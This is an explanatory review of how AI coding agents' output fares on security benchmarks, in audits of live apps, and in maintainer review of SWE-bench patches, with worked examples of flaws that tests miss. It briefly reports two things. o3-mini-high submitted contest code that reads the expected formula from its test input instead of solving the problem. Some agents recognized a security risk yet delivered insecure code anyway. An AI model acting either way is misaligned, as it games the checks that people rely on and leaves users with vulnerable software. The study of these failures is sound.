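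Small differences between published scores mean little. For SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, Endor Labs found that 7.8% of solutions were secure, while Zhao and colleagues report 11.8%. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* quotes other SusVibes figures, 61% working and 10.5% secure, apparently from an earlier version of the benchmark.

BaxBench tests security more directly. A model writes the back end of a web application, the part that runs on the server, and expert-designed exploits then attack it. A successful exploit leaves little doubt that the flaw is real, but a failed one rules out only that attack. The benchmark has 392 tasks and covers 13 CWE types. According to Kadam, exploits in the original experiments succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs. In Kadam's own 2026 run, the leading closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, produced working programs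 that withstood the exploits on 56% to 59% of tasks. The strongest open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for others to run, did so on 40% to 52%.

These scores are higher than those on SusVibes, but BaxBench tasks involve writing new applications and cover fewer types of flaw. SecureVibeBench is closer to SusVibes in design, since it also recreates past vulnerabilities in existing codebases. Zhao and colleagues, who use its earlier name, SecureAgentBench, report that it covers 11 CWE types and that its changes average 42.5 lines, compared with 175 for SusVibes. Kadam's review describes the same pattern on SecureVibeBench, where even the best agent produced few solutions that were both correct and secure.

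### Flaws in applications that are already online

Benchmarks test for flaws chosen in advance, but in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) looked for any flaws they could find in 200 live web applications. The applications came from public repositories where AI agents, mainly Claude Code and the app-building service Lovable, had written at least 90% of the code.

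Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, audited each codebase, using two sets of security instructions. Another agent tried to confirm the reported flaws with harmless probes of the live application. Two of the researchers, both with security expertise, independently reviewed the remaining candidates and kept a flaw only if both considered it exploitable. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 of the 200 applications and rated about two thirds of them high or critical in severity.

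Broken access control, which includes missing ownership checks, was the largest category, with 339 flaws affecting 64% of the applications. There were also 199 injection flaws and 176 authentication failures, such as missing identity checks. Of all the flaws, 658 (55.5%) arose because the code broke a security rule that the user's request hadn't spelled out.

The study doesn't report whether these applications had test suites. They worked well enough to go online, but that is weaker evidence than passing a serious set of tests.

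The audit may also have missed flaws. Two outside security researchers reviewed 20 of the applications and found nothing the audit had missed, so Deng and colleagues put its miss rate below 15% (3 divided by 20). That bound is on the share of applications with a missed flaw rather than the share of flaws missed, and it excludes flaws that both groups overlooked.

The security firm Theori reported 434 confirmed flaws in a smaller sample of 28 generated applications, an average of 15.5 each, compared with 5.9 in the study by Deng and colleagues. Theori sells the scanning platform it used, and the two samples contain different applications, so the difference in averages doesn't show which method is more thorough.

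### How different types of flaw get through

**Missing ownership checks** are hard for both tests and scanners to catch. A scanner might have a rule that every page needs a login check, but an invoice page could satisfy that rule and still show customers each other's invoices. To catch this, the scanner would need a rule specific to the application that customers may see only their own invoices, because another application might deliberately let colleagues share them.

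Security checks can also be missing from only part of a program. In one application that Deng and colleagues audited, an agent added an API key check, a kind of password check for programs, to a new group of requests but not to 11 older request handlers. Functional tests of the older handlers would still pass because those handlers had not changed.

A missing time check is just as easy to overlook. In a SusVibes task, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote login-session code that stored a maximum age and read the session's creation time, but never used them to check whether the session had expired. A stolen session cookie, the data that keeps a user signed in, would therefore work months after it should have expired. A typical test signs in and uses the session immediately, so it doesn't cover expired sessions.

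**Business-logic errors** let someone use permitted steps to get a result the business never intended. For example, a shop might calculate an order's total by multiplying each item's price by its quantity and adding the results. If a customer orders one laptop for €900 and minus eight pairs of headphones at €100 each, the total comes to €100. Tests that use only positive quantities pass. A scanner is unlikely to flag an ordinary multiplication, and a negative quantity might be valid in another program, such as one that records returned goods.

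**Injection** flaws are the ones scanners have the best chance of catching. In these flaws, a program treats data supplied by an outsider as code or as a command. Scanners such as GitHub's CodeQL can use taint analysis to trace data from where it enters the program to where it could do harm, and report any route without a recognized safeguard.

In one SusVibes task, an agent had to turn links written by a website's editors into HTML. It copied each address into the page unchanged. This works for ordinary web addresses, which a functional test would normally use. But an address that starts with `javascript:` contains code, and clicking the link runs that code with the reader's permissions. If an administrator clicks it, whoever wrote the link can act as an administrator.

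A safeguard can also be present but in the wrong place. An old version of the html-sanitizer library removed dangerous code from web pages and then converted unusual characters to standard ones. Compagna explains how an attacker could write a script tag in full-width characters, which look like ordinary ones but have different codes. The sanitizer treated them as harmless text, and the conversion then turned them into a working tag. A scanner that treats all sanitized data as safe would miss this flaw, because both steps are correct and only their order is wrong.

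**Resource exhaustion** means making a program use so much time, memory or storage that it stops serving other people. Text-matching patterns are a common cause. The pattern `^(a+)+$` accepts any string made up only of the letter a. Given thirty a's and an exclamation mark, a typical matcher tries every way of dividing the a's into groups, over 500 million in all, before rejecting the string. Each extra a doubles the work. A test with a short string would finish instantly and miss the problem. Some scanners recognize this kind of nested repetition, but they may be unable to detect that an upload page needs a size limit. The classification that Deng and colleagues used has no separate category for resource exhaustion, so their study doesn't show how common it is.

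**Exposed secrets** don't stop a program from working, and a program with a password written into its code may be easier to test than one that has to get the password from elsewhere. Scanners look for strings that resemble known types of key, so they can miss a disguised key. In one application, the agent had instructions to protect an OpenAI key by shifting each letter one or two places along the alphabet, which changed the opening `sk-proj` to `ul-qtpl`. A scanner that searches for the usual prefix would miss this key, but anyone reading the code could use the comment beside it to reverse the shift.

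Secrets can also leak through files that a program creates. Another agent wrote a backup feature that exported the database to files, apparently assuming the user would keep them out of the public repository. The user published the files, which contained names, email addresses and hashed passwords.

**Weak cryptography** can pass the obvious test, which encrypts a message, decrypts it and checks that the result matches the original. Deng and colleagues found an application whose `encrypt` function only converted text to Base64, a standard way of writing data that anyone can reverse without a key. This passes the test because decoding the Base64 returns the original message. A scanner may flag outdated encryption methods by name, but this function contains no encryption method to flag.

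In another application, an agent wrote code that called an encryption function that doesn't exist. The error handling caught the failure, and the program continued without effective encryption. A test that saved a secret and read it back could still pass.

**Unsafe configuration** may lie outside the code that a test or scanner examines. Deng and colleagues cite a vulnerability in sites built with Lovable, where weak database access rules let people read other users' data without signing in. If those rules exist only in the settings of a hosted database, a scan of the source code can't check them. Functional tests can also pass with the wrong settings, because a database that lets everyone read everything also lets users read their own records.

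### What scanners find, and what they report by mistake

*An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet et al., 2024) tested scanners on 815 human-written code changes that had introduced 319 known vulnerabilities in 92 open-source C and C++ projects. A single scanner could give a warning in a vulnerable function for 52% of the changes. This measure is generous because it counts any warning in the function, and at least 76% of those warnings had nothing to do with the vulnerability. Scanners missed 22% of the changes because of limits in their rules.

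If a scanner flags a vulnerable function for an unrelated reason, a reviewer who reads the whole function may still find the vulnerability. But an agent that only removes the flagged code could leave the vulnerability in place and get a clean report.

A scanner can also return no findings because it has no suitable rule. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven models from around 2024 on 81 Python tasks designed to elicit flaws of 12 CWE types. In a case like the /safedir function, CodeQL flagged an image page written by Google's Gemini that let visitors request any file on the server. But it found no instances of six of the 12 types, including three that its rules didn't cover. The researchers used GPT-4o to search for those six instead, but a language model can also miss flaws or report ones that don't exist, so its findings need checking too.

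Fewer scanner findings don't necessarily mean safer code. Kadam had models revise their programs using an analyzer's findings. This left fewer findings than generating several versions and choosing the best with an analyzer-based ranking. But it made no clear difference on two test-based security benchmarks, BaxBench and CWEval, for any of the four models tried.

Kadam then compared 29 published techniques for making generated code more secure, all on the same model. By raw score, 23 of them triggered fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than the sampling method did, but only six produced a larger share of programs that both worked and passed security tests. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, so this is rough evidence about any particular technique. As a group, though, the techniques reduced warnings much more often than they increased the share of working programs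 that passed security tests.

Veracode's widely quoted finding is that models complete roughly 55% of coding tasks securely. Veracode gave models tasks that invited four types of weakness and graded the results with its own scanner, so a program counts as secure if the scanner finds none of the weaknesses it was looking for. A missing ownership check or an order form that accepts negative quantities wouldn't affect the score.

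Veracode sells that scanner, so it has a commercial reason to publicize insecure code. The 55% could also be too low because of false alarms or too high because of missed flaws. It is best read as a pass rate for one scanner on a narrow set of tasks, and it can't be compared directly with the 11.8% or 37.4% from SusVibes.

AI auditors search more widely than fixed rules allow, but someone must sort through the many reports they produce. In the Theori study, 8,827 raw detections led to 434 confirmed flaws, about one in twenty. Raw detections can include duplicates, so the rest were not necessarily all false alarms.

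Deng and colleagues ran four audits per application, which produced 11,150 raw reports. Merging duplicates and removing flaws that AI hadn't introduced left 2,125 candidates. An automated exploitability check reduced these to 1,287, and human review removed another 101. The remaining 1,186 confirmed flaws amount to only about one for every nine raw reports, but 56% of the distinct candidates.

### Which flaws have become rarer?

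Flaws that scanners can detect have declined most clearly. Among the 13 current models in Kadam's comparison, those that did better in programming contests had far fewer security findings per thousand lines of code (a correlation of −0.97). They also did better on BaxBench and CWEval, so the improvement extends beyond scanner results.

There is less evidence about particular types of flaw, and it is older. In 2025, Veracode reported that newer models were getting better at avoiding outdated cryptography and SQL injection, where an outsider's text changes a database command. It found no improvement for cross-site scripting, the kind of flaw in the `javascript:` link, or for log injection, where an outsider adds misleading entries to a program's records. The first two often have a standard fix, such as a newer algorithm or a safer database call, while making text safe to display depends more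 on where it will appear.

None of these studies tracks how often successive models omit ownership checks or make business-logic errors. Deng and colleagues did test whether newer models repeat the flaws from their audit. They selected 70 flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of three models, reintroduced the flaw in 39.5% of runs, compared with 25.7% for Terra, the middle model, and 26.2% for Sol, the strongest. For flaws that came from unstated security rules, the rate was 40.9% with Luna and 24.2% with both Terra and Sol.

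The wording of the request mattered as much as the model. Adding that the code should be production-ready reduced Terra's rate to 11%, while a detailed technical request raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally. In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw returned, about a fifth, the agent explicitly recognized the risk but still delivered the insecure code.

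Newer models sometimes infer an access rule that nobody mentioned. One task on the Endor Labs board comes from the home-automation program Home Assistant, where the original code served an error log as an ordinary file that anyone on the network could read without signing in. According to Compagna, Fable 5.1 read the code for serving files, found that it skipped the login check, and put the log on a page that required a login. No other pairing Endor Labs had tested got this task right.

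## How does an expert find a flaw that the tests missed?

A security specialist reviewing the invoice page from the previous section would usually start by deciding which outcomes must never happen and who might try to cause them. The specialist then finds where outsiders' data enters the program and follows it to every operation that could do harm, looking for missing checks. If a check seems to be missing, the specialist works out a specific input that should cause one of those outcomes, runs it, and keeps it as a test that fails until someone fixes the flaw. People rarely follow this order strictly, but each step is necessary.

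### Reviewing the invoice page

The page shows any invoice to anyone who has signed in. It comes with two tests:

```python
def test_owner_sees_invoice(client, alice, alices_invoice):
    sign_in(client, alice)
    reply = client.get(f"/invoices/{alices_invoice.id}")
    assert reply.status_code == 200
    assert "120.00" in reply.text

def test_visitor_is_refused(client, alices_invoice):
    reply = client.get(f"/invoices/{alices_invoice.id}")
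    assert reply.status_code == 401
```

Here `client` stands in for a browser, 200 is the web's code for success, and 401 means the visitor has to sign in. Both tests pass.

The request left out the rule that customers may see only their own invoices. Another customer is the person most likely to break that rule, but the tests cover only the owner and a stranger.

Untrusted data is anything an outsider can choose, such as the number in the web address. Text in the database can also be untrusted, because a customer may have typed the company name that appears on an invoice. The signed-in customer's identity is safer, since the server reads it from a session cookie that it signed itself.

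| Data | Who controls it | Where it goes | Checks on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | anyone signed in | database lookup | it is a whole number, and an invoice with that number exists |
| Company name | the customer who typed it | the web page | the template makes special characters harmless |

The whole-number check rules out injection through the address. Flask, the web framework in this example, makes special characters harmless by default, so the reviewer only has to confirm that the template doesn't switch this off. But nothing checks that the invoice belongs to the customer requesting it.

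This is only a suspicion, because the missing check could be somewhere else, such as in the database's access rules. To confirm it, the reviewer needs a counterexample, a specific case in which the program breaks the rule. Alice owns invoice 4031, and Bob has an account but no invoices. On a test copy of the shop, the reviewer signs in as Bob, requests invoice 4031 and receives it. The original tests couldn't have revealed this, because their data included only one customer.

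The reviewer then writes the counterexample down as a security test:

```python
def test_other_customer_is_refused(client, bob, alices_invoice):
    sign_in(client, bob)
    reply = client.get(f"/invoices/{alices_invoice.id}")
    assert reply.status_code == 404
```

A 404 ("not found") response is better here than "forbidden", which would reveal to Bob that the invoice number is in use. On the old code, the test should fail because the page returns 200, which also confirms that Bob was signed in and that the invoice exists. A looser test that accepted anything except 200 would pass even if the sign-in had failed or the server had crashed.

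The repair is to look for an invoice that has both the right number and the right owner:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = Invoice.query.filter_by(
        id=invoice_id, customer_id=current_user.id
    ).first_or_404()
    return render_template("invoice.html", invoice=invoice)
```

All three tests now pass. The owner's test is still useful, because a repair that refused everybody would pass the other two if it returned the expected codes. Replacing the invoice numbers with long random ones would make them hard to guess, but the new test would still fail because Bob could open the page if he had the address.

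The reviewer should also look for the same mistake elsewhere, perhaps in the page that downloads the invoice as a PDF or the one that emails it again. PentesterLab's *How AI-Generated Code Is Changing Secure Code Review* (2025) warns that generated code often contains near-copies of the same function, and that these copies can differ in security. This is the opinion of a company that sells code review training, and it comes without data, but the check takes little effort.

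### Running the new test on both versions

A new test can be wrong too, especially if a model wrote it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) took tests that a model wrote to close gaps in existing test suites and ran them on patches known to be correct. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on this correct code. The researchers examined six of the faulty tests and found a definite bug in each, such as a wrong import path or a check that required the opposite of the documented behaviour.

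The researchers also had a model judge whether each new test would block a particular cheating patch that the old tests had accepted. The model approved 92 tests over four runs. Running the code could confirm or refute 61 of these approvals, and 30 of those were wrong. Fourteen of the wrongly approved tests failed on the correct patch, and the other 16 passed on both patches.

Both kinds of mistake are easy to catch by running the test on the flawed code, where it should fail for the expected reason, and then on the repaired code, where it should pass.

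### Four ways of searching one application

The invoice flaw is easy to find once somebody thinks of Bob. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) compared what different kinds of search find in OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with nearly four million lines of human-written code. Clinics and hospitals in several countries rely on it. The study repeats one that Austin and Williams published in 2011 on two smaller medical records systems.

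In systematic testing, people write test cases in advance and then follow them. Students and researchers wrote 131 such cases based on a public standard for web security. In one, an administrator tries to create a user with the password "Passw0rd", which the system should reject as too common.

In exploratory testing, people decide what to try next as they go. Sixty-two graduate students on a security course each did this for three hours, recording their screens and talking through whatever they found.

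The other two techniques were automated. Two dynamic scanners started from six of the written test cases, altered the messages a browser sends, and checked how the running application responded. Two code scanners searched the source code of all 43 modules. Researchers reviewed the results of all four techniques and merged duplicates, so each mistake in the code counted as one vulnerability.

| Technique | Vulnerabilities | More severe | Found by no other technique | Found per hour by student teams |
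|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Dynamic scanners | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Code scanners | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

The four techniques found 1,033 different vulnerabilities, and 1,003 of them (97%) were each found by only one technique. The code scanners shared only one finding with the other techniques. It was a set of error pages that revealed details of the system, and all four techniques found it.

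The overlap is small largely because the techniques examine different things. The code scanners reported 233 functions that didn't properly restrict which requests they accepted, and 56 places where the program might leave a database connection or similar resource open. Both problems are hard to notice when using the application through a browser. The explorers found 119 of the 150 more severe injection flaws, many by typing a short script into a form and seeing it run on another page. People also found all 12 failures to log security events. Like missing ownership checks, these failures may leave no code for a scanner to flag.

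The severity column depends heavily on the researchers' decision to downgrade those 233 functions, which the code scanners had rated as highly severe. They did this partly because a dynamic scanner had given a similar flaw a low rating. Without this change, the code scanners would be credited with 375 additional severe vulnerabilities, over twice as many as the explorers. The claim that exploration finds the more serious flaws is therefore weaker than the table suggests, though the lack of overlap doesn't depend on the ratings.

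The hours are also hard to compare. Exploration took 186 hours (62 students for three hours each), plus the time researchers spent checking 484 reports. The full search took more than 20 hours with each of the two code scanners and one of the dynamic scanners. The rates in the last column come from a separate comparison of student teams on smaller tasks, using a slightly different pair of code scanners.

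Students found flaws faster by exploring than by reviewing scanner reports. But the researchers, who had more practice, found an estimated 18 to 32 vulnerabilities an hour with the code scanners. The students' exploring rate also counts a flaw again each time another student finds it. They found 185 distinct vulnerabilities in 186 hours of exploring, or about one an hour.

A person exploring a system alone may find very little. In earlier research by Austin, Williams and their colleagues, six people explored one system for a combined 30 hours and found eight vulnerabilities. On two other systems, one person found a single vulnerability in 14 hours and another found none in 15. Elder and colleagues suspect different counting rules explain part of the gap between the two studies.

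Most of the students had little experience in security, and their median time in industry was one year. Neither group of human testers used the source code, because reading all of it would have taken far too long. The study therefore provides little evidence about how much a specialist finds by tracing data through code, as in the invoice example. It is better evidence that a team shouldn't drop one kind of search because another has already produced a long list of findings.

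### How contest programmers break accepted solutions

Competitive programming has specialists in edge cases. Contestants write programs to solve mathematical puzzles, and hidden tests decide whether each program is right. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the contest site Codeforces builds these tests. Experienced contestants write deliberately flawed solutions, and the problem's author has to strengthen the tests until they reject every one. During a contest, users can also "hack" a solution that has passed by submitting an input that makes it fail. The site adds each successful hack to the final tests.

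Suppose a problem asks for the smallest number of coins that make up a given amount, and someone submits this:

```python
def fewest_coins(coins, amount):
    count = 0
    for coin in sorted(coins, reverse=True):
        count += amount // coin
        amount %= coin
    return count
```

A function meant to make an amount with the fewest coins might use as many of the largest coin as it can, then move on to the next largest. With coins worth 1, 5 and 10, this gives the right answer for any amount, because each value divides the next. Someone trying to break the function would look for the assumption behind it, which is that taking the largest coin first never uses more coins than necessary. That assumption fails with coins worth 1, 3 and 4. To make 6, the function uses 4, 1 and 1, although 3 and 3 would do.

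A programmer who can't see the flawed assumption can try a stress test, which compares the submission with a slow but obviously correct program on many small random inputs. For coins, the slow program could try every combination. That would take too long for large amounts, but counterexamples are often small, and the slow program provides a test oracle where there was none. Like any test, a stress test can share the original author's misreading of the problem.

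In *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a hack succeeds when the input obeys the problem's rules, a trusted solution handles it correctly, and the target program fails on it. Bob's request for Alice's invoice is similar in that the shop lets any customer make it, but there is no trusted solution to compare the shop's response with, so the reviewer has to know what the right response is.

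### What olympiad medallists saw in failed code

LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of 584 contest problems. To learn why models fail, Zheng and colleagues had medallists from international programming olympiads read 250 rejected submissions line by line, 125 from OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 from human contestants with similar ratings. For each one, they recorded whether the mistake was in the idea or its implementation.

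The model's submissions had 34 more errors in algorithm logic than the human ones, but 25 fewer implementation errors. Only the human code had mistakes in setting up variables and formatting input or output. Clean code can therefore be poor evidence that the algorithm is right, and a reviewer may do better to question the algorithm before checking individual lines.

The model also failed on the examples printed in the problem 45 more times than the humans did. It could not run its code before submitting, so a coding agent would probably catch most of these errors. All the models did badly on problems that have to be split into many separate cases, and on inspection the researchers identified missed edge cases as a prominent reason.

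In one problem, a program has to work out a hidden formula by making queries. The model o3-mini-high submitted code that checks whether its input already contains the formula, as it would when users test hacks. If it does, the code prints the formula; otherwise, it prints a fixed guess. The program would pass a test whose input included the formula, but a person reading the code would immediately see that it makes no attempt to solve the problem.

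These results have two limits here. The tests had already rejected all 250 submissions, so the medallists were explaining known failures, which is easier than finding a flaw nobody suspects. The models are also from early 2025.

*Idea First, Code Later* (2026) applies a similar review to newer models before they write any code. Annotators read the models' written explanations of how to solve contest problems. In one case, GPT-5 had to track paths through a tree, a branching structure that starts from a single root. Its explanation counted from the root to a given point but ignored the part from there to the ends of the branches. An expert who notices this omission in the explanation doesn't have to look for it later in the code.

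### Can models find the counterexamples themselves?

In early 2025, language models mostly couldn't find such flaws. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) collected incorrect programming contest submissions for which human experts had found counterexamples. The best system tested, o3-mini on its high setting, found counterexamples for fewer than 9% of them, even though it could run code and see the results. Its contest rating suggested that it could solve up to 48% of the same problems from scratch, so solving a problem and finding a flaw in someone else's solution seem to be somewhat different skills.

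About a year later, Shi and colleagues reported much higher rates. Their system attacks contestants' programs that pass a weaker set of tests but fail the contest's official ones. One part reads a program and can run small experiments to confirm a suspected bug. Another part writes code to generate the attacking input, since an input may contain 100,000 numbers, too many for a model to type out. If an input breaks the problem's rules, the system tries again.

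The system broke 64.8% of the programs with DeepSeek V3.2, 51.4% with GPT-5-Mini and 35.7% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. When DeepSeek V3.2 answered without its usual step-by-step reasoning, its rate dropped to 23.8%. Expert programmers inspected 600 of the resulting inputs and confirmed that every one was valid and made its target fail.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the 9% and 64.8% come from different collections of programs, the first made up of programs that experts had broken and the second of programs that a known set of stronger tests rejects. Still, a model that can break at least half of a set of plausible but wrong programs is useful to a reviewer.

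It is less clear how much the success depends on understanding the code. Shi and colleagues say their system targets each program's specific weakness, but removing the part that analyzes the program lowered the success rate with GPT-5-Mini only from 51.4% to 49.9%. Removing the repeated attempts lowered it to 46.6%. Most of the successful attacks may not have needed the separate analysis.

Some attacks need specialist knowledge. About 0.4% of the programs compared pieces of text by their hashes, which are short numbers calculated from the text. Two different pieces can have the same hash. A module built to exploit this weakness used known mathematical methods to construct such pairs, and it broke all of these programs.

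*Solvita* (2026), a system for solving contest problems, contains an AI attacker that works similarly to a human reviewer. It must describe the bug it suspects, and if the description is weak, it must run an experiment before trying again. It then writes a program that prints exactly one valid input meant to trigger the bug.

For fewer than 5% of problems in the CodeHacker experiments, experts still had to write or repair the programs that check whether an input is allowed or an answer is right. The right answers always came from a trusted solution rather than from the models, and ordinary software rarely has such a solution.

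### Rules that aren't in the code

Suppose a coding agent writes a function that charges a customer's card and tries again if the payment company doesn't reply within ten seconds. The tests simulate a failed first attempt and check that the second one works. A payments specialist would ask what happens if the first charge went through and only the reply got lost, because the customer would then pay twice. The usual safeguard is to send the same unique key with both attempts so the payment company can recognize the repeat. A good test would simulate a lost reply and check that the card is charged only once.

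The same specialist would know that the Japanese yen has no cents. Many payment systems expect amounts in a currency's smallest unit, so code that multiplies every price by 100 is correct for dollars but charges customers paying in yen 100 times too much. The line looks reasonable to someone who has only dealt with dollars and euros.

Applying the invoice repair to medical records, so that only a patient's own doctors can open them, could be dangerous. If a patient arrives unconscious at another hospital, a doctor who has never met them may need to know about their allergies. Some medical systems allow emergency access and record it for later review. The right test would check that the unfamiliar doctor can open the record and that the system logs the access. A reviewer with no medical background could easily write a test that requires the system to keep that doctor out.

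These examples are constructed, and there is little documented evidence of how much such knowledge improves a review. In the OpenMRS study, four of the 12 student teams whose comments the researchers analyzed said that exploratory testing depends on knowing the application. That is the opinion of students who had just tried it, and the study didn't compare testers who knew the system well with those who didn't.

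The response from the OpenMRS team is somewhat better evidence. The team gave low priority to the many findings about error messages that revealed details of the source code, since anyone can read the code of an open-source program. Its feedback also led the researchers to remove five of the explorers' findings, which were either impossible to reproduce or not applicable. Here, knowledge of the project helped people judge flaws that others had reported, which is a different task from finding new ones.

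The medallists in LiveCodeBench Pro were specialists, but no group of ordinary programmers read the same submissions, so how much their training added is unknown. PentesterLab argues that flaws specific to an application's context will persist as simpler ones become rarer. That is still an opinion, though it fits the results on ownership checks. A direct test would give the same generated payment code to payments specialists and to equally experienced general reviewers, then compare what each group found. None of these studies ran such a test for payments or medicine.

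## What do experts find when they re-examine results that tests have graded?

The experiments that re-scored SWE-bench patches mostly used stronger tests to find mistakes, but METR used human reviewers. In a study published in March 2026, it asked four maintainers to review patches that models had written for SWE-bench Verified. It concluded that maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

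### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Five models wrote the patches: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 appear to have passed the tests. The other 31 failed, and the researchers used them to check whether the tests reject good patches.

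Each patch appeared as a pull request on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it was when the issue was open. The maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated, from 0 to 100%, how close the patch was to being mergeable. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches but not which ones, although they may sometimes have guessed from the style.

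METR made the review a little easier for the models than a real one would be by removing leftover debugging files from the patches and telling the maintainers to ignore whether a patch included proper tests.

### Adjusting for rejected human patches

The maintainers also reviewed 47 randomly chosen patches by the original developers. All 47 had been merged into the projects, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated these patches about 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over finishing touches that maintainers disagree about.

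Maintainers would have accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that had all been good enough to merge, so the researchers divide each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. Patches that failed the tests count as rejected.

On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below their test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps and the 68% baseline imply the following averages:

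| Patches | Pass the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developers' | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Models' | about 58% | about 23% | about 34% |

Maintainers rejected about 60% of the patches that had passed the tests, or about 42% after the adjustment. The "roughly half" in METR's summary falls between these figures.

The adjustment assumes that reviewers would reject 32% of good patches whoever wrote them. This may inflate the models' scores. If the projects have raised their standards since the human patches were merged, some of those rejections were reasonable, and the raw gap better reflects what a maintainer would do today. The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score for a raw 34% anywhere from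 63% down to 43%. The published error margins don't include this uncertainty.

The researchers also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as good if its maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models still scored about half as well as they had on the tests.

### Which rejections were for missed defects?

The maintainers could reject a patch for three main reasons, illustrated here with the `last_items` function. A patch that still returned the whole list for k = 0 would fail on core functionality. A patch that fixed that case but raised an error whenever k was larger than the list could break other code, such as the page that requests the last 50 messages. A patch that worked perfectly could still have a code quality problem if it duplicated a function the project already has.

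Only faults in core functionality and damage to other code are defects that the tests missed. A project may reasonably reject badly written code, since someone has to maintain it, but functional tests aren't meant to detect bad style.

METR shows the share of rejections for each reason in a chart but doesn't state the percentages in its text. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes the researchers as saying that basic functional errors accounted for "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. So maintainers found defects in patches that had passed the tests, but the headline doesn't mean that half of such patches don't work.

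The reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in core functionality. Claude 4 Opus had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only problem was code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in that area.

The study had no category for security, so its results don't support some commentators' claim that the maintainers uncovered hidden vulnerabilities. A maintainer who noticed one could have mentioned it in the written comments or filed it under core functionality, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to look for vulnerabilities, and maintainers aren't necessarily security specialists.

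### How far the result can be generalized

The maintainers worked without continuous integration, the system that normally runs a project's tests and style checks on every pull request. The researchers told them the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have led some to look less carefully for functional mistakes. But they could also have been more cautious because they couldn't run the checks themselves.

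The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to review comments. Human contributors usually can, and the original patches may have gone through several rounds of review before they were merged. If a maintainer's only complaint is that a patch duplicates an existing function, an agent could perhaps fix it in a minute. METR says better prompting would probably solve many of the quality problems, and it doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

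Four reviewers is also a very small sample. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there may reflect an unusually strict reviewer or an unusually strict project. The error margins come from resampling the patches, so they don't account for how much the gap might change with four different maintainers.

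It's unclear whether the gap between test scores and adjusted acceptance rates is growing. Across the study's five models, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster, but the difference isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. It falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best available when released. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came out in late 2025, so these estimates are very weak evidence about today's models.

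Joel Becker, one of the researchers, has warned against reading too much into the gap. The Decoder reports his view that even a tenfold shortfall closes quickly if AI capabilities double every three to six months. By one of the study's measures, the shortfall was about sixfold. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had about an even chance of passing the tests on tasks that take a person 50 minutes, but it had the same chance of satisfying the maintainers only on tasks that take eight minutes. These estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks take similar amounts of time.

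### The smaller study of 2025

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier trial on harder tasks, in which METR's own researchers reviewed the code. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue.

The agent's solutions passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. The researchers then reviewed one pull request for each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge. Eleven had failed the maintainers' tests. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One of the four had a fault in its core functionality, the study's only case of the tests missing the kind of defect they are supposed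 to catch.

The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing pull requests mergeable. One came from a task to cut text by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one. The agent's function behaved like the human-written one, but it was longer, repeated some checks on its inputs, and did not use an existing function for counting characters.

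In another task, the agent had to write a function that runs a given piece of code, the callback, once for each item in an array or similar object. The agent's version skips any position where nothing is stored, but the human version runs the callback there too. Given an object with a length of 3 but nothing in position 1, the human version runs the callback three times, the second time with an undefined value, while the agent's version runs it twice. None of the project's six tests included a gap. The reviewer wasn't sure which behaviour was right, although skipping gaps seemed to match JavaScript's own convention. A maintainer of stdlib-js might have settled the question immediately, and having maintainers as reviewers is one advantage of the 2026 study.

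The two studies differ too much to show that models went from producing no mergeable patches to producing some. The human patches changed more than 500 lines on average in the first study and about 17 in the second. Missing tests also counted against a patch in the first study, while reviewers in the second were told to ignore them.

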